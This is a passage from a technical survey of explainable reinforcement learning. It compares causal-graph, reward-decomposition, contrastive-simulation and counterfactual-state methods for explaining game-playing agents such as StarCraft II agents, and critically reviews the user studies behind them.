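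The paper notes that programs can look for such concepts automatically, but people still have to group, prune and align what they find. The translation can also leave out the real reason for an action. If an agent responds to the exact position of one enemy soldier and the graph contains only the number of soldiers, no answer can mention that position.

#### Many units at once

*CausalXRL* objects that tying arrows to actions is impractical in games where a player commands many units. Each type of unit can do only a few things, so an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base will be present whenever those units are destroying the base, which a viewer can already see on the screen. The circular answer to "why attack?" also tells viewers only what they can already see.

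Its stronger objection is that, in a strategy game, a change in one variable may result from many orders that both players give at the same time, so no single action can label the arrow. Five units with four possible orders each already allow 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

The StarCraft II match avoids this by treating "attack" as one order for the whole army. That works for questions about the army as a whole, but not for someone who wants to know why one soldier turned back. *CausalXRL* doesn't test its objection experimentally, because it excludes action influence models from its comparisons on the grounds that they explain something different.

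Removing the actions from the arrows also has a drawback. In a MicroRTS graph, an arrow from barracks to light soldiers means that more barracks lead to more soldiers. Before the program can answer "why did the agent build barracks?", somebody still has to tell it which variable that action changes.

### What does the hand work gain?

The main benefit is that the answers use words the questioner already knows. A designer who plays StarCraft II will choose variables such as barracks and army size because players think in those terms. Learning the arrows from data doesn't remove the work of choosing variables, since *CausalXRL* still depends on features that experts have named.

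The designer can also choose the level of detail, though more of it didn't help participants in the 120-person experiment.

The graph is also easy to criticise. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* argues that every such graph simplifies reality, and that its strength is to make the simplification explicit and open to scrutiny. A StarCraft II player who saw the graph without the depot arrow would probably soon ask why depots affect nothing. The same player might read a dozen text answers about barracks and soldiers without noticing the omission, so it makes sense to show people the graph along with the text.

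## Can the causal graph be learned instead of drawn?

A program can learn the graph's arrows from records of play, but a person still has to choose the variables. The program can also only find influences that showed up in those records. Two methods learn the arrows for games, one with independence tests and the other with regression trees. If people wrote the agent's decision rules, a program can instead derive much of the graph from those rules.

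### Finding arrows with independence tests

Yu and colleagues simplify the task by separating the variables by time. The possible causes are the state variables and the action at one step, and the possible effects are the state variables at the next. Since an effect can't come before its cause, every arrow runs from the earlier step to the later one, and the program never has to work out an arrow's direction.

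For each possible cause and effect, the program runs a conditional-independence test, which checks whether the cause still helps to predict the effect when all the other possible causes are known. For example, barracks and depots both become more numerous during a match, so the number of barracks now is correlated with the number of depots at the next step. But the number of barracks adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the current number of depots and whether the agent is building one. The program therefore draws no arrow from barracks to depots.

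The test must account for the action because the policy makes the action depend on the state. If an agent builds depots mainly when it has many barracks, a test that ignored the action would produce a false arrow.

Yu and colleagues prove that this test identifies the right arrows, whichever policy produced the records, under two assumptions. The first is that variables at the same step don't influence each other. This can fail in a game with long steps, because if the enemy destroys a barracks halfway through a step, the agent trains fewer soldiers in that same step. The second assumption, called faithfulness, is that every real influence shows up in the data. It fails if two influences cancel exactly or, more often, if a variable never changes. For example, if an agent always keeps 12 workers, the records contain no evidence of what the number of workers affects.

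A person also sets a threshold for how easily an arrow passes the test. For LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, Yu and colleagues used 0.05 to explain an agent they had already trained and 0.4 to train a new one. In their proof, a higher threshold lets in more arrows, which makes the model's predictions more accurate but the graph harder to read. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so doubling the variables makes it about eight times as long.

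### From one graph to an arrow for each action

The tests produce a single graph for all actions. An arrow from money to marines means that money affects the number of marines under at least one action, but the graph doesn't show which one. An action influence model needs this information.

The obvious solution is to split the records by action and run the tests on each part. This leaves little data for rare actions, and it is impossible if the actions are continuous. Yu and colleagues instead train a small neural network for each effect, which learns how much weight to give each cause under a given action. The weight of cause i is

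αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k · q)).

Here kᵢ is a list of numbers the network learns for variable i, and q is a list it computes from the action alone. The sum covers all the state variables that the tests identified as causes of this effect. The action gets the remaining weight, so all the weights add to 1. The program then drops every arrow whose weight is at or below a second threshold, and this leaves an action influence model.

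Suppose, with invented figures, that for the number of marines under the action "build marine", the products k · q are 2 for barracks, 1 for money and 0 for depots. The weights are then 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 removes the arrow from depots, while a threshold of 0.05 keeps it. Whether the explanation can mention depots therefore depends on a threshold chosen by hand.

Because the total is fixed, ten equally important causes of an effect would each get a weight of about 0.09, and a threshold of 0.1 would remove them all.

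The weights also depend on the action but not on the state. In StarCraft II, a player needs one supply depot before building any barracks, so only the first depot makes barracks possible. But the arrow from depots to barracks has the same weight whether the player is building the first depot or the eighth.

### Simulating the fact and the foil

To answer a question about an action, the program uses its learned equations to simulate the next few steps. The simulation starts with that action, and the agent's policy chooses the later ones. The program then copies the variables for each step, draws the arrows for that step's action, and keeps the paths that lead to reward. For a "why not?" question, it runs a second simulation that starts with the foil.

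This definition fixes two faults in the original action influence model. It compares two simulated futures, whereas the original compared the state before the agent's action with the state after the foil. It also keeps the variables whose values differ or that occur in only one of the futures, which the original formula failed to do because it used an intersection sign.

Yu and colleagues give an example from Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns 1 point for each. At each step it chooses to build a worker, a marine, a barracks, a supply depot or nothing. In the example, the agent has seven depots, one barracks and no marines, and builds more depots. The full answer lists the changes over four steps: depots rise from 7 to 11, then barracks from 1 to 6, and finally marines from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. The minimal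 answer keeps only the marines and the reward, so a newcomer can't tell what depots have to do with marines.

According to the paper, this chain means that the agent builds depots to meet the requirement for barracks and to make room for marines. But the agent already had seven depots and a barracks, so it had already met that requirement, and it probably had room for six marines too. The arrows correctly describe the game but don't explain why the agent chose to build more depots in this state.

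Simulating the foil could show whether the extra depots were a mistake. They probably were if building barracks straight away would have produced more marines. However, the worked examples answer only "why?" questions.

### How many of the arrows are right?

Nobody has a complete list of the true arrows in StarCraft II, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment with known equations and many misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly. Splitting the records by action scored 97.0 per cent, and using the attention weights without the independence tests scored 90.0 per cent.

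The environment has five variables and four actions, so there are 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 possible dependencies, of which 26 are in its equations. If accuracy means the share of the 100 that a method gets right, assuming that every variable depends only on its own previous value would score 92 per cent. Attention weights alone do worse than this baseline. The full method makes fewer than one mistake in 100, which is very good for a small environment that satisfies the method's assumptions.

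In Build-Marine, the program recovered several rules of the game: barracks require a depot, marines come from barracks, depots limit the number of marines, and building costs money. But it found no arrow from workers to money, although workers bring in money in StarCraft. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having built too few workers in training to reveal the connection. An answer to "why build a worker?" therefore can't mention money, even though money is the main reason to build one.

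The graph learned for LunarLander has a similar gap. The program found no causes for the variable that records whether the spacecraft has come to rest, because the agent's play provided too little evidence about it. Yu and colleagues also infer that coming to rest is not important in the agent's policy. That inference is too strong, because an agent could be trying to land and rarely succeeding.

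The independence tests did remove one clear error. Without them, when the agent built depots, the network gave game time a weight of 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots. The explanation shown to people would have been that there were four depots because the game time was 140. The agent had always built more depots as the match went on, and the network represented this habit as a rule of the game.

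Removing the arrow is correct if the goal is to explain how the game works. But the connection with time might be very useful to someone who wants to know why this policy builds depots, because an agent that acts by the game clock would produce exactly this pattern. Tests that hold the action fixed are designed to filter out such habits.

Yu and colleagues also use their model to simulate play for training agents, and these agents scored about as well as agents trained with dense, uninterpretable models. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model to train and explain an agent makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. The argument has some force because the model shaped what the agent learned, whereas the original action influence model plays no part in training. But the policy is still a separate neural network. In Build-Marine the game time is part of the state,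 so the network could learn from simulated matches, as easily as from real ones, to choose actions based on the time.

### Estimating effects with regression trees

*CausalXRL* looks for arrows between features such as "number of barracks" and "number of light soldiers", without attaching actions to the arrows. It estimates the size of each influence and keeps the arrows whose influence is clearly not zero.

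For each pair of features, the program fits a model called Bayesian additive regression trees, which adds up the predictions of many small trees and gives a range of uncertainty. The model uses the values of the other features to predict how much one feature will change. To estimate the effect of barracks on light soldiers, the program compares two predictions, one with an average number of barracks and the other with one standard deviation more, while keeping everything else the same.

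Repeating this across the records gives many estimates of the effect. The program draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of them are all above or all below zero. For example, it would draw an arrow if that middle range ran from 0.05 to 0.40, but not if it ran from −0.10 to 0.40. The program therefore tends to miss influences that are positive in some situations and negative in others. *CausalXRL* describes the rule as conservative and suggests grouping the estimates into clusters to recover such influences.

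The method assumes that the chosen features include every common cause of any two of them. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the danger of omitting one with the example of doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. Severely ill patients do worse whatever the treatment, so a good treatment looks harmful in the records.

The same thing could easily happen in MicroRTS, where the features are counts of units and don't include their positions. Enemy soldiers near the base might lead the agent to train more soldiers and might also kill some of its workers. In the records, training soldiers would then appear to reduce the number of workers.

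The published algorithm also predicts the change in a feature without using that feature's current value, a cause it could have included. A team with ten light soldiers can lose more of them in the next battle than a team with one, and it probably has more barracks. The algorithm may therefore attribute part of the effect of already having many soldiers to the barracks. The depot equation in the original action influence model had the same omission.

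#### How sensitive is the graph to the 95 per cent rule?

*CausalXRL* compares the graphs for intervals of 90, 95 and 99 per cent. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent removes five arrows, including those from the blue team's bases to its workers and from the red team's barracks to its heavy soldiers. Both arrows reflect rules of the game, since bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy soldiers, so a stricter interval can remove true arrows. An arrow from red barracks to blue workers, which matches no production rule but may reflect a real strategic influence, survives at 95 per cent and disappears only at 99.

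Some true arrows are probably weak for the same reason the link between workers and money was missing in Build-Marine. If a team nearly always has one base, its records contain little evidence about what a second base would do.

#### Predicting the agent's actions

*CausalXRL* treats the action as another variable in the graph to test whether the learned models match the agent's behaviour. The arrows into the action show which features predict the agent's choice. This graph describes the policy more closely than an action influence model does, because an action influence model treats the action only as a cause.

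The table gives the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly. PongDuel is a two-player version of Pong, and MicroRTS-Lite is a reduced version of MicroRTS.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | Learned causal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

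The causal models score 2.7 percentage points lower than the decision tree in CartPole and 5.7 higher in MicroRTS-Lite. The improvement may not come from the causal graph, because the causal method combines the predictions of several models, each made of many trees, and so is much more flexible than a single tree. A better comparison would have used the same regression method with all the features and no graph. The test also included only records in which the action had at least one cause in the graph, so the percentages don't apply to all of the agent's play.

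#### Speed

The program built each graph in half a second or less. Two standard algorithms based on independence tests, PC and FCI, took up to 23.2 and 8.7 seconds. The difference hardly matters at these sizes, since 23 seconds is a short wait for a graph that is needed only once.

The difference could matter with hundreds of variables. *CausalXRL* argues that its computation grows only with the square of the number of variables, while the computation for methods based on independence tests can grow far faster. The faster growth applies to algorithms like PC, which may test each pair many times against different sets of other variables. Yu and colleagues need only one test for each pair, because the order in time settles the rest. Their number of tests therefore also grows with the square of the number of variables, although each test takes longer as variables are added. *CausalXRL* didn't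 time Yu and colleagues' method.

The half-second figure also looks too low. With 14 features there are 182 ordered pairs, so the program would have to fit each pair's model in under three milliseconds. The time may not include the fitting.

#### Eight experts

*CausalXRL* also reports a study with eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years of experience. They saw a state from a MicroRTS match and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. Each player did this under two conditions, with different questions in each. In one, they could inspect the causal model for that state. In the other, they could look back at earlier states and see SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

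All eight answers were correct with the causal models, compared with four of eight without them, so four players did better with the models and none did worse. If the explanations made no difference, a result this one-sided would still occur about one time in eight. The paper calls the evidence exploratory.

The questions also favoured the causal models. One asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and a player could look for the answer among the graph's arrows from enemy heavy soldiers. The results therefore show that experienced players can read the graph, but not that they understood why the agent chose its actions.

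For example, in one state in the paper, the graph indicated that both ranged and heavy soldiers would reduce the number of enemy heavy soldiers. The agent built a ranged soldier, which killed an enemy heavy soldier. When the researchers simulated building a heavy soldier instead, it killed one too. The graph was right about both, but because either choice led to a kill, the kill can't explain why the agent preferred the ranged soldier. The arrow from ranged soldiers was somewhat stronger, which may be why the agent preferred them, but nobody tested whether the policy responds to that difference.

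The paper left action influence models out of its tests because they explain something different. That is a good reason not to compare prediction scores, but a study with people could still compare the two kinds of explanation, since both are meant to help someone anticipate the agent. The experts even rated the graphs on questions adapted from the 120-person StarCraft II experiment.

### When people wrote the controller

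A program can build a causal model of an agent's decision-making if the agent follows a behaviour tree, which is a control program written as a tree of conditions and actions. Behaviour trees are common in robotics and computer games. A "sequence" node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, and a "fallback" node runs them until one succeeds.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) turns these rules directly into arrows. In a sequence, for example, the second branch runs only if the first succeeds, so the graph gets an arrow from the first branch's result to whether the second runs. This requires no data or statistical tests, but a person still has to list what each condition and action reads and changes, and describe how the state variables influence each other.

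To answer "why A rather than B?", the program changes one earlier variable at a time, recomputes everything that follows, and keeps the changes that lead to B. It tries combinations of two or more only if no single change works. In one example, a robot running a memory exercise ends the task instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. The explanation is that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower the robot would have repeated the sequence. The action influence model's answer about the barracks lacked this kind of condition, which here comes from the robot's actual rules.

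Love and colleagues tested the program on 1,800 pairs of runs with randomly generated trees. The two runs in each pair differed in one starting variable, and the program had to explain the first difference in behaviour. Behaviour differed in 687 pairs, and the program's explanation included the changed variable every time. It also did so in all 196 cases where behaviour differed in a simulated memory exercise with 26 state variables.

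However, a perfect score was almost certain. The program tries changing every earlier variable, and changing the right one back restores the original behaviour, so the program will find it if its model is correct. The test is a good check for programming errors, but it can't reveal mistakes in the information people supplied. If someone forgets to list an input, the program can't find explanations that depend on it.

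The program can also find too many explanations. In the memory exercise it returned almost ten on average and as many as 37, so somebody would still have to decide which to mention. It works only if the same inputs always produce the same result, which rules out games with dice or hidden cards unless the program can replay the same random events.

None of this works directly for a neural network, which has no written rules to convert. One could train a behaviour tree to imitate the network, but that tree would only be another surrogate policy.

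### Learning why a policy succeeds or fails

Someone trying to improve an agent may care less about a single action than about why some matches go well and others badly. To answer this question, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random change to each action before the agent carries it out and record the total reward.

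A program then compresses all the states and actions of an episode into one number, Z, chosen so that

total reward ≈ a + b × Z.

Z must also change predictably when the agent's actions are randomly changed. The program learns a second formula that uses only the changes to the actions to predict how far Z should move, and this prediction has to match what happens to Z when the agent carries out the changed actions. To keep Z readable, Kekić and colleagues build it as a sum of contributions, one for each variable at each moment, which they can plot as a heat map.

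They tried this on two agents that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. One did better when the pendulum started on the right and swung clockwise than when it started on the left and swung counterclockwise, although the task is symmetrical. The other often raised the pendulum and then let it tip over, and the summary showed that more torque in the negative direction near the end would help. For a simulated robot that plays table tennis, the summary linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early. It also indicated that balls far to the outside or close to the net were harder to return, which agreed with where 400 missed balls had passed the racket.

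Because the changes to the actions are random, a hidden common cause can't explain the link between them and the reward. This is stronger evidence than a graph learned from the agent's normal play can provide. The proof that only one summary is correct applies more narrowly, because it assumes that the system's random noise is additive and that an exact summary exists.

The method doesn't replace the action influence model, because it produces heat maps for the whole policy and can't explain why the agent built a depot rather than barracks at a particular moment. It also suits continuous actions, such as the torque on a pendulum, rather than discrete ones, since adding 0.1 to "build barracks" is meaningless. For discrete actions, Kekić and colleagues suggest altering the numbers that control the policy's choice, but they haven't tested this.

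### What does a person still have to do?

Choosing the variables remains manual. The StarCraft II interface provides hundreds of them, and Yu and colleagues reduced these to six before they ran any tests. *CausalXRL* describes a four-stage procedure for this choice:

1. Experts watch selected clips and independently propose features, with a definition and a reason for each.
2. They discuss disputed features while looking at the same clips.
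3. They vote to accept, reject or merge each feature, and a vote can count for more if the expert is more confident.
4. A programmer writes code to compute the accepted features and checks it against the experts' own labels for new clips.

Learning the causal graph could easily take as long as drawing the nine-variable StarCraft II graph by hand. Learning saves labour mainly in larger games.

People also define the parts of the reward. In Yu and colleagues' method, the user specifies how each part depends on the state and the action, and can choose which parts an explanation covers. LunarLander has rewards for approaching the target, slowing down, staying level and several other things, but the published chain shows only two of them because the full chain would be too complicated. Choosing other parts would change the account of what the agent was trying to do.

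Learning the graph replaces an expert's judgement about each arrow with general assumptions. A player who doubts the arrow from army health to destroyed buildings can think of battles in which it would or wouldn't hold. It is much harder to judge the assumptions that 14 features include every common cause and that nothing important happens within a single step. An expert's errors are therefore easier to see in the graph than errors caused by false assumptions.

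Hand-drawn and learned graphs tend to contain different errors, so it makes sense to combine the two methods. A StarCraft player looking at the learned Build-Marine graph would notice at once that it has no arrow from workers to money. The designer could then make the agent build extra workers in some of its matches, add those records and run the tests again. If the arrow appeared, both the experiment and the player's judgment would support it.

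## How do explanations without a causal model answer the same questions?

Several methods can answer "why did the agent build a supply depot and not barracks?" without a causal graph. Some compare the rewards that each action is likely to bring, some simulate what would follow each action, and others look for a similar state in which the agent would have built barracks. These methods were tested on other tasks, such as choosing university courses and driving on a highway, so the depot answers below are illustrations with invented numbers.

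### Counting how often an action leads to reward

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain the recommendations of a planning program that is given the probability and reward of every outcome. For each situation that brings a reward, the program calculates how many times the agent can expect to reach it after a given action, counting later visits for less. It then multiplies each count by the situation's reward and adds the results to get the action's expected return.

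Suppose that destroying an enemy unit or building earns 1 point and that the frequencies are as follows:

| | Build supply depot | Build barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Enemy building destroyed | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Expected return | 7.2 | 6.9 |

The program looks for the smallest set of terms that proves the depot is the best action. For every term it leaves out, it assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 0 here. Neither 4.0 nor 3.2 alone is more than 6.9, so it has to use both. If every other action, including barracks, had an expected return below 3.5, the 4.0 for enemy units would be enough.

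A template then produces an explanation such as "Build supply depot is the best action because it is likely to destroy an enemy unit about 4 times, and an enemy building about 3.2 times, which is as high as any other action."

The last phrase is misleading. The program uses "higher than any other action" only if the frequency is about twice the next highest, so it describes 3.2 and 2.8 as if they were tied. The answer also leaves out the army, because the program reports only situations that bring reward.

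The answers are usually short. In a course-advising task, one term was enough in 134 of 182 states, and two in the rest. In a task of prompting people with dementia to wash their hands, explanations needed between two and six of the 19 possible terms, with more needed when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

Khan and colleagues showed course recommendations to 37 computer science students, each of whom rated three of the program's explanations. Students could understand 59 per cent of the explanations without further information, and 71 per cent contained information that helped them decide. They initially disagreed with 26 recommendations but accepted nine of these after reading the explanations. This is evidence that the explanations persuaded students, but not that students understood them. Explanations from human advisers were easier to understand for 65 per cent of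 students.

Students kept asking why one choice was better than another, often because they preferred a different action. The program can now answer by filling in the same templates for the student's preferred action, though the paper reports no test of this feature. For the barracks, the answer would also include the frequencies 4.1 and 2.8, so the reader could see how close the decision was.

The baseline sentences in the 120-person StarCraft II experiment included neither frequencies nor comparisons with other actions, so the experiment didn't test the full method.

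When a planner chooses the action with the highest expected return, comparing returns explains both why the action was good and why the planner chose it. A model-free StarCraft II agent doesn't choose actions this way. Somebody would have to supply the probabilities for a model, and the proof would then apply to the best action in that model, whether or not the agent took it. If the agent built a supply depot but barracks were better in the model, the program could not produce a sufficient explanation for the depot. A developer would at least learn that either the agent had made a mistake or the model was wrong.

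### Comparing two simulated futures

In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) simulate what would happen, rather than counting rewards. The foil can be a whole course of action. In their example, the user asks why an agent crossing a grid goes up and then right instead of going right as far as the wall and then up. The action influence model can't answer this question because it compares only single actions.

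The program turns the foil into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's estimates:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).

Here Q_t is the agent's estimate of the return from action a in state s, Q_I is the bonus, and Q_f is the value the foil policy uses. If the agent's estimates are 7.2 for the depot and 6.9 for barracks, a bonus of 0.33 for barracks makes the foil policy build barracks.

The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the present state, by the factor

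exp(−(d/σ)²),

where d is the distance from the present state and σ is a setting. At a distance of σ, 37 per cent of the bonus is left, and at 3σ almost none. The foil policy therefore builds barracks for a while and then gradually goes back to playing as the agent would.

The published formula for the bonus would not work for this question. It uses the immediate reward for the foil action minus the immediate reward for the agent's action. Building either structure gives no immediate reward, so the bonus would be zero and the "foil" policy would build a depot. The subtraction also seems to be backwards, because a foil with a lower immediate reward would get a penalty. Using the gap between the agent's two estimates, as in the example above, avoids both problems.

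The program then simulates both policies for the same number of steps, using a model of the game that somebody has to supply or train. Classifiers label the simulated states with concepts that a person has chosen, such as "next to a forest" in the grid. The program then fills in a template with the concepts and outcomes that occur in only one of the simulations. For the depot, the answer might be: "Over the next 20 actions, building a depot leads to an army of more than 30. Building barracks leads to an army stuck at its limit."

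This is a good contrastive answer because it leaves out whatever the two futures share, as Lipton's condition requires. But it can also leave out differences in amount. If the agent destroys ten enemy buildings in one future and two in the other, "enemy building destroyed" is true in both, so the answer omits it. To include the difference, someone would have to define a concept such as "more than five enemy buildings destroyed".

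If the game involves chance, the program can follow the most likely outcome at each step. Even if each outcome has a probability of 0.9, a 20-step path has a probability of only 0.12, so the "expected" consequences will usually not happen exactly as described.

Yu and colleagues also compare simulated futures, but their learned graph shows which variables changed which others. Without a graph, the reader can see that a depot leads to a larger army but not how.

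In a pilot study, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for the grid agent and chose the one that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's strategy to those of a single action, and preferred more information to less. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next move in the grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of single actions seem trivial. The study measured only preferences, so it doesn't show whether either kind of explanation helped people understand the agent.

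### Splitting the expected return into parts

Reward decomposition uses the numbers that the agent itself compares when it chooses an action. In the method of Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a designer splits the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each part. The total is

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … ,

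and the agent picks the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred one action to another, the program subtracts the estimates part by part.

Take a version of the StarCraft II match that also penalises losses. All the numbers here are invented.

| Part of the reward | Build supply depot | Build barracks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy units destroyed | 5.2 | 4.3 | +0.9 |
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 4.1 | 3.6 | +0.5 |
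| Own workers lost | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Own soldiers lost | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Own buildings lost | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 7.2 | 6.9 | +0.3 |

A reader can take in a whole table of five parts, but a shorter answer would help when there are a dozen. The program therefore looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of the depot add up to 1.2. Enemy units alone contribute only 0.9, but enemy units and enemy buildings together contribute 1.4, so the program reports these two and leaves out the workers.

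The program then looks for the disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. Without the smaller advantage, enemy buildings, an advantage of only 0.9 would remain. The loss of soldiers, at 1.0, is enough to outweigh this, so the program reports it and leaves out the agent's own buildings.

The original interface shows the result as a bar chart, but a template could turn it into a sentence: "The agent expects a depot to lead to more destroyed enemy units and buildings than barracks would, and this outweighs the extra soldiers it expects to lose." Unlike the action influence model's answer, this one is based on a real comparison with barracks. The total also shows that the decision was close.

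Khan and colleagues also look for a smallest sufficient set, but they assume the worst case for every term they leave out. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's actual estimates for the disadvantages, so their explanations are usually shorter.

These numbers come from the agent, not a surrogate, but they don't show how the agent arrived at them. If the agent valued depots highly because of the game clock, the table would show only that it expects more destruction from a depot.

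#### How the agent learns the parts

The parts can also be misleading, depending on how the agent learned them. HRA, an older training method, estimates each part as if all later actions will serve that part alone. The estimates for gold and treasure are therefore each based on the agent going to get that item, even if it can't get both.

Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world. An agent trained with HRA stands directly below a treasure that ends the game when taken. The agent keeps walking into a wall instead of taking the treasure because it estimates that it will also get gold if it waits, but it never gets the gold.

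Their own method updates every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest *total*. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values if the agent stores its estimates in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though a simple network's estimates came very close to the true values in the grid world.

The parts also helped the researchers find faults. In LunarLander, the agent's choices depended mostly on shaping rewards, which designers add to speed up learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. For an agent trained with HRA, some parts that could only be penalties had large positive estimates, which led the researchers to a problem in the training algorithm. A causal graph of the game would not have revealed either fact, since both concern what the agent had learned.

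### Do people understand the reward parts?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested bar charts of the reward parts with 124 people who had no background in AI. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent has to attack something in one of four areas of the map. One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the map that most affect the agent's estimates), a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Participants predicted the agent's choice at 14 points in the game and saw the explanation after each prediction. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

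Only the group that saw both saliency maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). Bars may still help on their own. The two groups that saw bars, taken together, did significantly better than everyone else (p = 0.012), although the people who saw both explanations contributed to that result. The same comparison for saliency maps gave p = 0.086.

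The prediction results were less encouraging. None of the explanations was best throughout, and people showed no sign of improving as they saw more explanations. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At four others, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right. When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

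Too much information was probably part of the problem. People given both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The bars also revealed a mistake in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for hitting friendly units even though the agent almost never hit them. It had learned these estimates while it was still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units. Eight participants noticed that the agent overestimated this risk, and all of them had seen the bars. Showing the agent's estimates accurately, even when they are wrong, is valuable to anyone who wants to know how the agent chooses.

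#### Bars or well-chosen moments?

A policy summary shows an agent at selected moments, usually those where its choice matters most. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared such summaries with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested 127 people on a highway-driving task and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. Participants saw either important moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars, and judged which parts of the reward each agent gave more weight to.

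The bars significantly improved these judgements in both games, while the important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Overall, people who saw bars did no better with important moments than with random ones, but combining bars with important moments seemed to help with agents whose preferences were nearly equal. For a driving agent that valued speed only slightly more than changing lanes, people got 55 per cent of the comparisons right with bars and important moments, and 44 per cent with bars and random moments.

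The test suited the bars well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. A participant asked whether an agent prefers speed or changing lanes can pick the taller of the two bars. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers decided which answers were correct using the agents' play and their estimates. The bars displayed the same estimates, so they partly revealed the answers. The researchers trained the agents with HRA, and the paper doesn't check whether the bars matched the rewards the agents went on to collect.

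The names on the bars may matter as much as the numbers. In the study by Towers and colleagues, the reward forecast that did poorly for most goals split the expected reward by time step instead of by named part. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different agents and questions.

### Watching what would have happened

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) also shows viewers the agent's real future and an alternative one together in a video. In the alternative, the agent takes its second-best action once and then follows its own policy for seven steps. In a highway example, the two futures appear as two cars that gradually separate.

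For the StarCraft II question, the video would show one match in which the agent builds a depot and another in which it builds barracks, but only if barracks was the agent's second choice. If the second choice was to attack, the video would compare building a depot with attacking, which the user did not ask about. Amitai and colleagues say the program could let users pick the action instead.

Forcing a single action may also make too little difference. An agent forced to build a barracks might build the depot at the next step, and the two matches would soon look almost the same. The researchers recognise this weakness and suggest forcing a sequence of actions, which is similar to van der Waa and colleagues' use of a foil policy.

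Two experiments compared reward bars with the videos. Participants again judged which parts of the reward each driving agent prioritized. In one experiment, each person saw only one kind of explanation. In the other, everyone saw videos, bars and the two together, each for a different agent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation | 115 people, one kind each | 49 people, all three kinds |
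|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's play only | 31 | not tested |
| Video of both futures | 42 | 40 |
| Reward bars | 45 | 48 |
| Video and bars | 64 | 63 |

The videos and the bars did not differ significantly in either experiment (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064), but the combination was significantly better than either alone. They probably complement each other because the bars show what the agent was trying to gain and the video shows what that looks like on the road.

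It is less clear that videos or bars work alone. The paper describes both as better than random, but its sample question offers a choice between two parts of the reward. If those were the only options, guessing would be right half the time, and people who saw only one type of explanation were right less often than that.

People's preferences did not match their scores. Of the 49 people who saw all three, 28 ranked the video first and 26 ranked the combination last, although they had done best with the combination. One participant called it "too confusing".

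### Finding a state in which the agent would act differently

The methods so far keep the state the same and change the action. A *counterfactual state* is instead a similar state in which the agent would choose a different action. It can answer "why not barracks?" with an example of when the agent would build barracks.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways to find states where the agent would take a different action. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network on recorded play to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a state where it takes another. The three versions of a method called RACCER instead search states that the agent can reach in a simulator. They favour states that take few actions to reach, lie on a path the agent would probably take, and are unlikely to be missed because of chance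 events.

The test used a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, where the agent decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. The researchers picked 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them.

| Method | How it finds a state | Time per state | Features changed | Results that are possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
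| GANterfactual-RL | rewrites the present state | under 1 millisecond, after at least 14 hours of training | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER-HTS | searches a tree of future actions | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | evolves sequences of future actions | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | goes back and evolves a different past | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

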